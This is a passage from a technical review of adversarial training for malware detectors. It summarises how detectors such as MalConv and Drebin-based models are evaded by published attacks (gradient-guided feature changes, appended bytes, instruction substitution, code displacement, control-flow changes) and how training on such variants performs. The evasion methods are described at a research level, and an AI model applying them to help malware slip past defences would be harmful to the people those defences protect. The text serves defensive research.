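# Adversarial training for malware detection: computational cost, coverage and transfer to unseen attacks

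## How malware detectors learn, how they are evaded, and what adversarial training does

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or recording what people type. Antivirus products once recognised it mainly by signatures, which are fingerprints of files that analysts have already captured, so signatures cannot identify entirely new malware. Over the past two decades developers have added machine learning. A learned detector is a statistical model that a developer fits to a large collection of files labelled malicious or benign and then applies to new files. Such models catch some malware that no analyst has seen before, but an attacker can alter a malicious program so that the model classifies it as benign, without changing what the program does. The altered program is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the developer defends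 against this kind of evasion by generating adversarial examples while the model is still learning and training it to classify them correctly.

### What a detector receives and what it returns

Static detectors inspect a file without running it, while dynamic detectors run it in an isolated environment and record what it does. Commercial products combine the two, so an attacker has to get past the static detector, though that may not be enough (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019, *Malware Makeover*). Most adversarial training aims to harden the static detector.

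A model computes with numbers, so a file must first be converted into numbers. One way is to list properties that experts consider informative. Drebin, the standard scheme for Android apps, covers the permissions an app requests, the API calls in its code (calls to functions the operating system offers), hardware components and network addresses. It marks each property as 1 if present and 0 if absent, producing a long vector of zeros and ones. For Windows programs, experts have used the imported libraries, particular strings and the randomness of the bytes. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark, supplies feature vectors and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats, along with a separate set of evasive malware.

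Other detectors take the raw bytes and learn their own features. MalConv, the network researchers attack most often in this literature, reads up to two megabytes of a Windows program. Its first layer replaces each byte with a vector of eight numbers, and later layers detect patterns in these vectors. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) also describes intermediate designs, some of which treat the bytes as pixels of a black-and-white image, while others work on a graph of the program's possible execution paths.

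Whatever the input, a detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the file is malicious. The developer chooses a threshold, and files that score above it raise an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that raise an alarm, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that do. Suppose a developer scores 10,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones. At a threshold of 0.5, 200 benign files raise an alarm (an FPR of 2%), as do 990 malicious ones (a TPR of 99%). At that FPR, a machine with 100,000 benign files would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and people who get too many false alarms ignore the product or switch it off. The developer therefore raises the threshold to 0.93, which only 10 of the benign files exceed, so the FPR falls to 0.1%. If 960 malicious files still exceed the threshold, the TPR at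 0.1% FPR is 96%.

Antivirus vendors often work at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, MalConv reached a true positive rate of 96.08% in *Malware Makeover*, and AvastNet, a similar network with a smaller input, reached 94.78%. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) instead reports results at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

The threshold also determines what counts as evasion. In the example above, a malicious file with a score of 0.90 has already got through, even though that score means it is very probably malicious according to the model. Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked malware samples that the detector classifies as benign, and they normally attack only samples that the detector caught beforehand. This makes models hard to compare, because each has its own threshold and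 catches its own set of malware. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the samples that all nine of their models detected. This makes the comparison fair, but the sets are small and contain only the most obvious malware. In one month, at the strictest threshold, 54 files remained.

### Why a program is harder to alter than an image

Research on adversarial examples began with images, which are comparatively easy to attack. An attacker can make any pixel slightly brighter or darker and still have an image, one that a person may be unable to tell from the original. A byte, like a pixel's brightness, takes a value from 0 to 255, but byte values are codes for instructions, addresses and data, and numerically close codes may be unrelated. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, compare this to a sentence in which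 one changed word can destroy the grammar or the meaning. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, which makes it useless to the attacker even if the detector classifies it as benign.

The difficulty takes another form when the detector receives feature vectors. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the space of actual objects, here the file space (often called the "problem space"), from the feature space, which contains the vectors. A feature mapping φ converts a file z to its vector x = φ(z). For software, this mapping usually cannot be inverted, because many different files can share one vector and many vectors correspond to no file. Because of this inverse feature-mapping problem, an attacker who computes the ideal evasive vector may find that no program produces it, or that no program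 producing it still does what the malware did.

In Drebin's representation of an Android app, an attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 by adding the corresponding permission or API call, which is usually possible. Turning a 1 into a 0 requires removing a feature, which may be the call the malware uses to send text messages or read contacts. Many studies therefore allow only additions. However, code that contains the wanted API call tends to bring in other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and these may raise the detector's score again.

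The same work lists four requirements for a realistic attack in file space. The attacker must be able to carry out the transformations, and these must preserve the program's behaviour. The altered program should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes should survive simple cleaning steps, such as the removal of code that never runs. Preserving behaviour is the hardest requirement to verify, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Researchers instead run tests or use only changes designed to preserve behaviour, though neither approach is perfect. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that a little over 91% of the files from their attack still behaved like the originals, while earlier attacks preserved behaviour in less than half of files or failed completely.

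*Phantomware* (2026) argues that the set of working variants of a malware program is discrete and so constrained that it may contain none that evades a given detector. In that case, no search algorithm will succeed. With images, by contrast, an attacker with a large enough budget can expect to find an evasive variant. A lack of evasive variants makes the detector harder to evade, but it also limits the defender, who needs them as training material and may get few or none from some samples.

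### What attackers know and what they change

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and learned parameters. This attacker can compute gradients to find whether a small increase in each input number would raise or lower the model's error, and by how much. A black-box attacker can only submit files and look at the answers. Definitions differ on what the answer contains, which makes a large difference in practice. *Malware Makeover* gives the black-box attacker the score, so the attacker can try changes one after another and keep those that help. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter setting in which the attacker learns only the label, malicious or benign. Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box, and how much they know varies widely. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020), for instance, lets them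 know the training data, the features and the learning algorithm but not the learned parameters or the defence. An attacker with partial knowledge can also build a substitute model, evade that, and hope that the same files evade the real target.

The white-box case matters most for adversarial training because the defender owns the model and so can generate training examples with full access to it. Testing robustness with white-box attacks also avoids an error that McFadden and colleagues warn about, which is mistaking a detector that is merely hard to get information about for one that is hard to evade.

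Attackers have to search for variants that evade a detector, because random changes rarely work. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas and colleagues took 100 malware samples for each of three detectors and made 200 random, behaviour-preserving variants of each sample. At most four samples evaded each detector. When they used the model's gradients to guide the same kinds of change, success rates were often close to 100%. A defence therefore has to withstand variants chosen to evade the detector.

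The attacks that recur in this field differ mainly in what they alter.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in feature space. It changes the feature vector step by step in the direction that raises the model's error, and after each step it pulls the vector back within a permitted distance of the original, called the attack's budget. PGD does not ensure that a program with the resulting vector exists.

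Mimicry attacks make the malware's features resemble those of benign files. They require benign examples but no gradients. A related file-space attack on Android apps copies self-contained pieces of code from benign apps into the malware, which adds features while leaving the original code in place. McFadden and colleagues use this method in REPLICANT, a system that learns from experience which pieces to add and when to query the detector. Across seven Android detectors, an average of 78.8% of REPLICANT's samples evaded detection.

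The Kreuk attack, named after the first author of the 2018 paper, leaves the original program intact and adds bytes where they are never executed, such as at the end of the file, tuning them to lower the detector's score. By adding fewer than a thousand bytes, Kreuk and colleagues got about 99% of their test malware past MalConv. A known countermeasure is to blank out the non-executable bytes before classification, if the defender can identify them.

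That countermeasure fails against attacks on the code itself. In-place randomisation (IPR) replaces instructions with equivalent ones, or changes their order and the registers (small storage cells in the processor) they use, without making the file larger. Displacement (Disp) moves stretches of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no net effect. Its budget, the percentage by which the file may grow, is typically between 1% and 5%. Software engineers had developed both techniques to protect programs, and Lucas and colleagues turned them into attacks in *Malware Makeover*. In their white-box tests, with ten attempts per file, Disp evaded each of the three detectors at least once for 92% or more of the files, compared with at most 52% for IPR.

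MalGuise, a black-box attack by Ling and colleagues, changes the program's control-flow graph, in which the nodes are blocks of instructions and the edges are the possible jumps between them. It splits blocks at the points where the program calls a function, which alters nodes and edges together. In 2024 its success rate mostly exceeded 95% against three research detectors and ranged from about 11% to 75% against five commercial antivirus products.

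Rates like these apply only to the particular attack and detector tested. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against MalConv in 2026, they reproduced a success rate above 90%. Against their own undefended detector, which reads programs as images, the same attack averaged 13%, while PGD succeeded every time. They attribute the difference to MalGuise making local changes, which the image network largely smooths away, whereas PGD can alter every pixel slightly. An undefended detector can therefore appear robust to one attack, and a study that tests only that attack will overestimate the detector's robustness.

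### The min-max formula and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the model's average error on the training files as small as possible. Adversarial training puts a search for the worst case inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The model is $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters θ. Each training sample consists of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is given that label. $S(x)$ is the set of permitted variants of $x$. For malware, these are the variants that a functionality-preserving change within the budget can produce. They all keep the label $y$, because disguised malware is still malware. The inner maximisation finds the variant $x'$ in this set with the largest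 loss. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over samples from the training data $D$, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to make this average worst-case loss small.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the permitted set with a three-feature example like this one. Suppose a malware sample has the vector [1,0,0], and the attacker may add features but not remove them. The permitted set is then [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. Suppose the current model gives these vectors scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. With the common logarithmic loss, which is −ln(score) for malware, the losses are about 0.11, 0.51, 0.36 and 1.61. Ordinary training would use the first vector, whose loss is small, and change the parameters little. Adversarial training uses [1,1,1], which has the highest loss, and adjusts the parameters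 until its score rises. [1,1,0] may then have the highest loss, so the next pass has to search again.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used a batch of eight files for each training step. Four were unmodified programs from the training data, included to keep the model accurate on ordinary files. For the other four, the system ran a shortened attack on programs eligible for attack, guided by the model's latest parameters. The training process then compared the model's outputs for the batch with the correct labels and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. The next batch required new attacks on the adjusted model.

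Studies differ in which files they alter. Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only the malware, not the benign files, reasonably assuming that honest developers do not want their software flagged as malicious.

The argument that training on worst cases reduces the worst-case loss comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a study of neural networks that made the min-max view standard. It relies on Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For smooth functions, the theorem implies that if the inner search has found the true maximum, a parameter change that reduces the loss at that point also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, which are not perfectly smooth and whose searches find only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The argument is more doubtful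 for malware, because the permitted set consists of separate points with no smooth path between them, and the search for the worst one can miss by a wide margin. A model trained against weak examples has learned to resist weak attacks, and this cannot be detected from its low training loss.

### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

Researchers use "adversarial training" to refer to several procedures. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three of them. In adversarial training proper, the developer generates new examples against the current model throughout training, as the formula requires. In adversarial retraining, the developer attacks the finished model once, adds the resulting examples to the original data and trains again. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer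 first makes some ordinary training passes through the data, then some passes on adversarial examples only.

The choice affects both the computation required and the protection gained. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training of a neural network takes 8 to 10 times the computation of normal training. Fine-tuning saves much of this, because the early passes need no attacks. Retraining needs only one round of attacks, and it also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees. However, its examples exploit the errors of the old model. The retrained model has errors of its own, which an attacker can search for, and it has never trained on examples that exploit them.

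Papers do not always distinguish adversarial training from retraining. Li and colleagues describe their defences against both PGD and MalGuise as adversarial training. They computed new PGD examples for every batch, but they ran MalGuise beforehand, against the undefended model, and trained on the stored results, which is closer to retraining. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) likewise reports that correctly labelled adversarial samples in the training data "consistently acted as adversarial training" and lowered evasion rates. The samples came from a dataset prepared in advance, so this is evidence for retraining. It cannot show how much would be gained by continuing to search for new adversarial examples against the current model.

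How useful adversarial training is for malware detection depends on three things that the formula does not settle. The first is computing time, because the inner maximisation has to run again for every batch and attacking a working program takes far longer than changing a vector. The second is coverage, because $S(x)$ can be enormous and training visits only a few of its members. How few are enough is an open question. The third is transfer to unseen attacks. The defender chooses $S(x)$ by deciding which changes to train against, but an attacker can make other changes, and the formula gives no guarantee for files disguised in those ways.

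## Generating training examples from feature vectors, and how many variants they cover

Malware variants take the least work to generate when the detector receives a list of features, because nobody has to rebuild and test a program. In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues used this approach to train a Windows detector on variants generated afresh at every step. Earlier malware studies had only retrained on stored variants. They also counted how many distinct variants the training reached and tested each of their models against each of their attacks, so their results can be used for a first check of whether coverage matters.

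### One training step on binary vectors

The dataset contained 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows programs. Together they used 22,761 different API calls, so each program became a vector of 22,761 zeros and ones. The researchers took 19,000 programs of each kind, used 60% for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. The detector was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each.

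Each training minibatch contained 16 programs, some malicious and some benign. For each malicious vector, a search algorithm (the solver) looked for the permitted variant with the highest loss under the network's current parameters. The variant it found replaced the original vector only if the variant's loss was higher. The benign vectors stayed unchanged, and the network made one parameter update on the mixed batch. Training repeated this procedure over the whole training set 150 times.

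A variant was permitted if it kept every 1 of the original, so calls could be added but never removed. This rule is too loose because side-effect features mean that many permitted vectors correspond to no program. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) defends training on such vectors anyway, arguing that a model that withstands the worst variant in a large set also withstands the worst variant in any smaller set inside it. The argument requires a search that finds the worst variant, and the model may lose accuracy by training on vectors that no real file could produce. The rule is also too strict, because an attacker can sometimes hide an API call from the feature extractor and so turn a 1 into a 0.

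### Counting the permitted variants

The malware [1,0,0] from the earlier example has four permitted vectors because each of its two zeros can stay as it is or become a 1. In general, a file that contains n of m possible features has

$$|S(x)| = 2^{\,m-n}$$

permitted vectors, and for the small example this is 2^(3−1) = 4.

Realistic feature vectors have far more variants. A malicious program with 100 of the 22,761 calls has 2^22,661 permitted variants, or about 4 × 10^6,821. Limiting the attacker to exactly ten added calls still leaves roughly 10^37 variants. Training passes over each file 150 times, so it can show the network at most 150 of that file's variants.

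Adversarial training therefore cannot include every variant, so it has to rely on the network generalising from a few well-chosen variants, selected by the solver, to the rest.

### Why the search is approximate

The worst variant is easy to find for a linear detector with this add-only rule. Each feature has a fixed weight, so the attacker adds every absent feature whose weight lowers the score. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, so nobody can identify the worst combination just by looking at the weights. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that finding the best discrete change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

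Solvers follow the gradient of the loss instead, but the slope at the current vector can point away from the worst variant. Suppose the network gives [1,0,0] a malware score of 0.9, gives either single addition 0.95, and gives [1,1,1] only 0.2. Adding either call alone raises the score, so a search that accepts only changes that lower it stays at [1,0,0], although the worst variant for the model is two additions away. The loss at [1,0,0] is higher than at any of its neighbours but not the highest overall, so [1,0,0] is a local maximum.

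A failed search can also leave the network with nothing to learn from. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates this with a single neuron whose input x′ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and whose loss is max(x′, 0)². The loss is highest at x′ = 1, but a gradient search can stop at x′ = 0, where the slope is zero. The loss there is also zero and gives no useful direction for updating the parameters.

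For images, this danger turned out to be smaller than expected. In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. If nearly all maxima have similar losses, it hardly matters which one the search finds. This was observed on handwritten digits and small photographs, where the search can move smoothly in any direction, and it is not guaranteed to hold for vectors of zeros and ones.

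*PAD* attempts to guarantee how close the attack comes to the best variant. Its training adds a second model that measures how unusual a vector is, and the attack has to keep this measure low while raising the detector's loss. Under certain smoothness conditions, and with enough weight on the second model, the combined objective has a single peak. Li, Cui and colleagues prove that after T steps on d features, the remaining gap to the best variant is at most exp(−cT/d) of the original gap, where c is a constant no larger than 1. For 100 steps and 10,000 features, that bound is 0.99 at best, which guarantees closing only about 1% of the gap, though the search may well do much better in practice.

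### Four solvers

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four solvers, each running for 50 steps from the original malware. They later used the same four solvers to attack the trained models.

The solver with deterministic rounding lets features take fractional values while it searches. At each step it moves every value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it between 0 and 1. Fifty steps are just enough to move a value from 0 to 1. The solver then applies one fixed threshold to all features, setting values above it to 1 and the rest to 0, and restores any original feature that was lost.

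Randomised rounding uses the same fractional steps but rounds each feature against its own random threshold. A value of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1 and otherwise becomes 0.

The other two solvers move directly between vectors of zeros and ones. Bit gradient ascent can set several bits in a single step, adding every absent feature whose slope is at least the root-mean-square slope over all features. Bit coordinate ascent changes one bit per step, choosing the feature with the steepest slope. Both return the visited vector with the highest loss.

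The small example shows why randomised rounding reaches more variants. If the fractional search ends at (1, 0.6, 0.3), deterministic rounding with a threshold of 0.5 always gives [1,1,0]. Randomised rounding gives [1,1,0] with a probability of 42%, [1,0,0] with 28%, [1,1,1] with 18% and [1,0,1] with 12%, so over many passes training is likely to include all four. The randomness only affects features with values between 0 and 1. If the slope for a feature points upward at all fifty steps, its value reaches 1 and both solvers add the feature.

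A solver that changes one bit per step can add at most 50 of the more than 22,000 absent calls in 50 steps, so all its variants lie close to the original. The other solvers can add far more.

### Evasion rates for every pairing

The researchers trained one model with each solver and one without any adversarial examples. They trained a sixth with an outside method by Kathrin Grosse and others. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of that method, which used the network's derivatives to choose entries to add to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The method raises the output of the network's "benign" neuron instead of the loss, so it does not follow the min-max formula exactly.

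The table gives the percentage of the 3,800 malicious test files that each model classified as benign. Unlike the attack success rate, this evasion rate includes files that the model misses even without an attack. The column for unaltered malware gives the percentage of those files.

| Model trained with | Unaltered malware | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Several bits | One bit | Grosse method |
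|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several bits | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One bit | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Each model detects malware altered by the attack it was trained on almost as well as it detects unaltered malware. The model trained with deterministic rounding misses 6.4% in both cases, and the miss rates of the others rise by at most 1.6 percentage points. A developer who tested each model only against its training attack would therefore conclude that all five defences had worked.

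Protection against other attacks ranged from almost complete to none. Either rounding solver evaded the model trained with one-bit steps 99.5% of the time, practically the same as with no adversarial training. Several-bit attacks rarely evaded the model trained with deterministic rounding, but the Grosse method evaded it 99.2% of the time. Randomised rounding produced the best model by a wide margin, but with more false alarms on benign files. The other three solvers each got at most 7.0% of malware past it, while the Grosse method got 35.0% past, or 1,330 of the 3,800 files.

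In this table, the model trained with randomised rounding resisted three solvers it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Later papers have summarised the table too harshly. Li and Li cite it as evidence that a network trained with one attack cannot resist the others, and *PAD* interprets it in much the same way. Their conclusion does hold for one-bit training.

Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018), in *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, tested whether the starting point of the search affected the results. They ran all four solvers from each of 200 random points in one malware sample's permitted set. The models trained with either kind of rounding or with several-bit steps kept the loss close to zero throughout, but the one-bit model did so only against one-bit attacks. These results agree with the table, but they come from one file and only 200 starting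 points, compared with 100,000 restarts per image in the 2017 study.

All these rates were also measured at a lenient threshold. The model without adversarial training flagged 8.2% of benign files, about eighty times the false-positive rate that antivirus vendors often use. The table doesn't show how much more malware would get through at a stricter threshold, or whether the models would rank in the same order.

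### Does coverage predict robustness?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for regions of the feature space where the network has seen no training examples and its decision boundary is therefore unreliable. Their blind-spot covering number measures how much of this space a solver A explores during training:

$$N_{BS}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{y\,|S^*_A(x)|}{2^{\,m-n}}\right]$$

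The numerator counts the adversarial versions of x that the solver produced. The label y is 0 for benign files, so their variants are not counted. The denominator is the number of permitted variants. Taken literally, the formula is of little use for comparing solvers, because every solver scores practically zero. For a file with 100 calls, even 150 distinct variants make up less than one part in 10^6,819 of the permitted variants.

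The researchers instead report a more practical quantity, the number of distinct malware vectors used in training, relative to ordinary training, which counts as 1.0. They estimated it with a Bloom filter, a compact memory that records which items have appeared without storing them in full. The filter converts each vector into several positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. If any of the bits was still off, the vector is certainly new. If all were already on, the filter treats the vector as a repeat, which is occasionally wrong because other vectors may have switched on the same bits. The count can therefore be slightly too low but never too high. It needs no extra attacks, so a developer can watch it while training runs.

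Randomised rounding reached a coverage of 4.0, several-bit steps 3.5, deterministic rounding 2.6, the Grosse method 1.6 and one-bit steps 1.0. The training set held about 11,400 malicious files, so over 150 passes the network saw a malware vector about 1.7 million times. A coverage of 4.0 corresponds to at most about 45,600 different vectors, so even the best solver mostly produced variants that the network had already seen. Huang and colleagues saw one way this happens when they traced randomised rounding step by step on one sample, running it against the model it had hardened. The solver's changes raised the loss slightly but were so small that rounding removed them, and the solver returned to the original vector.

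The measure's developers expected models with higher coverage to be more robust, and they report a correlation between the two. The evasion table can be used to check this. The highest rate in each row is the relevant one for an attacker who can choose among methods, while the mean over all five attacks represents an attacker who chooses more haphazardly.

| Model trained with | Coverage | Highest evasion rate (%) | Mean over five attacks (%) |
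|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1.0 | 99.5 | 79.5 |
| Grosse method | 1.6 | 69.3 | 41.2 |
| Deterministic rounding | 2.6 | 99.2 | 32.3 |
| Several bits | 3.5 | 68.4 | 28.9 |
| Randomised rounding | 4.0 | 35.0 | 12.1 |

The mean evasion rate fell with each increase in coverage, but the highest evasion rate did not always fall. Deterministic rounding covered more variants than the Grosse method, yet one attack that training had not prepared its model for got 99.2% of malware past it. The highest rate against the Grosse method's model was 69.3%.

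There are also only five models, so an agreement at least this close would turn up in 5 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 4% of the time, even if coverage were unrelated to the highest evasion rate. This would be only mild evidence for coverage even if the solvers differed in nothing else, and they also differ in how many features they change and how high a loss they find, either of which could be the real cause. Against the model without adversarial training, for example, one-bit steps had the lowest coverage but were also the weakest attack, with 41.7% evasion compared with 99.7% for the others. A cleaner test would keep one solver and vary only the number of distinct variants it supplies.

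The measure also does not capture some real differences. Ordinary training and one-bit training both have a coverage of 1.0, but under one-bit attacks the ordinarily trained model misses 41.7% of malware and the one-bit model misses 7.9%. One-bit training used different vectors from ordinary training, but no more distinct vectors in total.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the count ignores where the variants lie in relation to benign programs. A few variants near the boundary between malicious and benign may teach the network more than ten thousand in a region it already classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues projected training files and variants onto a two-dimensional map and coloured it by the network's verdict. For the model trained with randomised rounding, only one variant sat close to the boundary, compared with about three for several-bit steps and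 about seven for deterministic rounding. For one-bit steps, some variants lay well inside the benign region. The ranking by distance from the boundary thus matched the ranking by robustness. But the researchers knew the robustness ranking before they drew the maps, and they judged the distances by eye on a projection that reduces 22,761 dimensions to two. The maps are therefore a reasonable explanation of the results but weaker as independent confirmation.

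### Later tests of randomised rounding

Randomised rounding performed best in 2018, so it became a standard defence for later studies to test, mostly on Android apps. It did not keep its lead against one-bit attacks. In 2023, Li, Cui and colleagues trained a model this way on two collections of apps, Drebin and Malscan. Under the attack used to train it, the model caught 97.46% of the malware from Drebin and 99.16% from Malscan, but under one-bit attacks it caught 47.73% and 8.97%. In the 2018 experiment, a one-bit attack had got only 6.8% of malware past the detector.

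The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Li, Cui and colleagues used 10,000 Android features instead of 22,761 Windows calls, let the training attack remove features as well as add them, and ran the one-bit attack for 100 steps instead of 50. They point out that rounding-based solvers can change many features at once. A model trained on such distant variants may learn little about variants that differ from the original in only a few features. Whatever the cause, training with randomised rounding does not always transfer as well as it did in the 2018 table.

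In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) built a stronger attack for binary vectors, designed to succeed with as few changes as possible, and ran it on all 3,104 malicious test apps from Malscan. The attack typically had to change 4 features to evade an undefended network and 10 to evade the model trained with randomised rounding. Against the trained model, it succeeded on 51.35% of apps with at most 10 changes, 92.01% with at most 50, and 99.45% with no limit. The training made evasion harder, substantially so for an attacker who can make only a few changes, but evasive variants still existed for almost every app.

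Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's experiments also show that a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In *PAD*, projected gradient descent with the same kind of step as in training evaded the randomised-rounding model on Malscan less than 1% of the time. They report an evasion rate of 85.47% for this attack on the same dataset, against a separately trained model. They tuned the attack to each defence, allowed it 10,000 steps and rounded its results more carefully.

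Rounding alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. For another attack on this model, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi kept the fractional solutions fixed and changed only how they rounded them to zeros and ones. The attack succeeded on 26.10% of apps with the better of the two older rounding schemes, and on 68.36% with a scheme that considers the size and importance of each change. Randomised rounding weakened one of the two attacks they examined more than the other schemes did. This suggests that its advantage in training came from the variety of the variants it produced rather than from being better at finding the worst one. If so, a developer might gain from combining that variety with a stronger search, but a stronger search needs more computation at every training step.

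Even with vectors, fifty solver steps require fifty gradient computations before a single parameter update. *DeepTrust* (2025), which trains an Android detector on binary features, reduces this computation by adapting a faster method from image research. The method accumulates changes in one stored vector from step to step instead of starting each search from zero.

### Detectors for which the original is the worst variant

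A detector is monotone if adding a feature can never lower its score. The inner maximisation is then trivial, because the most evasive permitted variant of a malicious file is the file itself. A monotone detector that catches the original therefore catches all 2^22,661 variants without having trained on any of them.

Adding features to a program can lower its malware score in an ordinary network. The first layer adds up the weights of all the features present, so enough benign features can cancel the evidence from malicious ones. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, replace the sum with a maximum. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across all features, and combines these values with weights that cannot be negative. An added feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the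 score cannot fall.

Earlier monotone detectors caught less malware because no feature could count in a file's favour, so the model had to ignore everything that typically marks benign software. One such detector from 2018 lost about 13% of its detection rate. Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets largely avoids this loss because only its later parts have to be monotone, while the part that converts features into numbers is unconstrained. They tested it on Android apps from 30 consecutive months, against five attacks that could each insert up to 100 pieces of benign code. None of the attacks, including the white-box one, evaded it. It also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, when under attack.

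A detector designed never to lower its score when a feature is added provides a guarantee against additions that no number of sampled variants can. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes, and the score may well fall when a feature is removed. Herzog and colleagues note that attackers can use both removal and obfuscation, but exclude them from their tests.

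## What it costs to train on working programs

A realistic training example for a raw-byte detector such as MalConv has to be a program that still runs, unlike a feature vector. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues became the first to train a raw-byte detector on programs altered by IPR and Disp. Even after they sped up the attacks, one example could take from 30 seconds to a few hours to generate, and a full training run needed about 220,000 examples.

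### Making one working variant

Before an attack can change a program's code safely, a disassembler must work out where each instruction begins and ends and which instructions can jump to which others, because the raw bytes do not show this. It also groups the instructions into functions. Lucas and colleagues used IDA Pro, a popular commercial disassembler.

The attack then works through the program one function at a time, generating changes that should leave the behaviour intact. MalConv represents each byte as a vector of eight numbers, so replacing bytes shifts these vectors. The attack keeps a change only if the shift points broadly the same way as the gradient of the model's error, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is positive. For example, if each vector had only two numbers and the gradient was (0.3, 0.1), the attack would keep a change that shifts a byte's vector by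 (0.2, −0.1), where the cosine is about 0.7, and discard one that shifts it by (−0.1, 0.2), where the cosine is about −0.14.

If the altered program still scores above the threshold after one pass through all the functions (an iteration), the attack makes another pass, starting from the output of the last one. Later passes are useful partly because they can combine several kinds of change within the same function. But the passes have to run one after another, and a large program with complicated functions can take hours of processor time.

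Skipping the comparison with the gradient saves little or no time and makes the training much less effective. Lucas and colleagues also trained models on programs with random changes of the same kinds. Guided Disp examples took at most 20% longer to make than random ones. Disp attacks succeeded 90% of the time against the original model, 78% after training on random changes and 13% after training on guided ones. Training on random IPR changes gave no protection against IPR attacks, and the random changes took longer to make (478 seconds per program, compared with 132 for guided changes).

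### From 31 years to a few days

In earlier attack experiments, IPR had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per program, or about 74 minutes. Each training batch contained four adversarial examples, and it took 55,000 batches to go once through the original training files. Such a pass is called an epoch. At the old speed, one epoch would have required

$$4{,}424\ \text{s} \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 973\ \text{million seconds} \approx 31\ \text{years}$$

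of attacks, one after another.

The first saving came from stopping the attacks early. The earlier experiments had allowed up to 200 iterations, but most successful evasions needed far fewer. Most Disp attacks succeeded in a single iteration, and about a third of the successful IPR attacks did so within five. Lucas and colleagues therefore capped the training attacks at 1, 3, 5 or 10 iterations and trained on the resulting programs, even those that did not evade the model.

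They also repaired the attack code. Earlier experiments had only used programs of up to 512 kilobytes, but the new training set had programs of up to 5 megabytes, and some attacks on these took days. The researchers looked for unusually slow attacks, fixed several of the edge cases responsible and removed unnecessary computation. With a cap of five iterations, the average time fell from 2,116 to 132 seconds for IPR and from 233 to 63 seconds for Disp. With the larger set of programs, they also found a more serious fault. The code sometimes changed the same bytes twice in one iteration, which may have broken some programs. Fixing this did not noticeably reduce the attacks' success.

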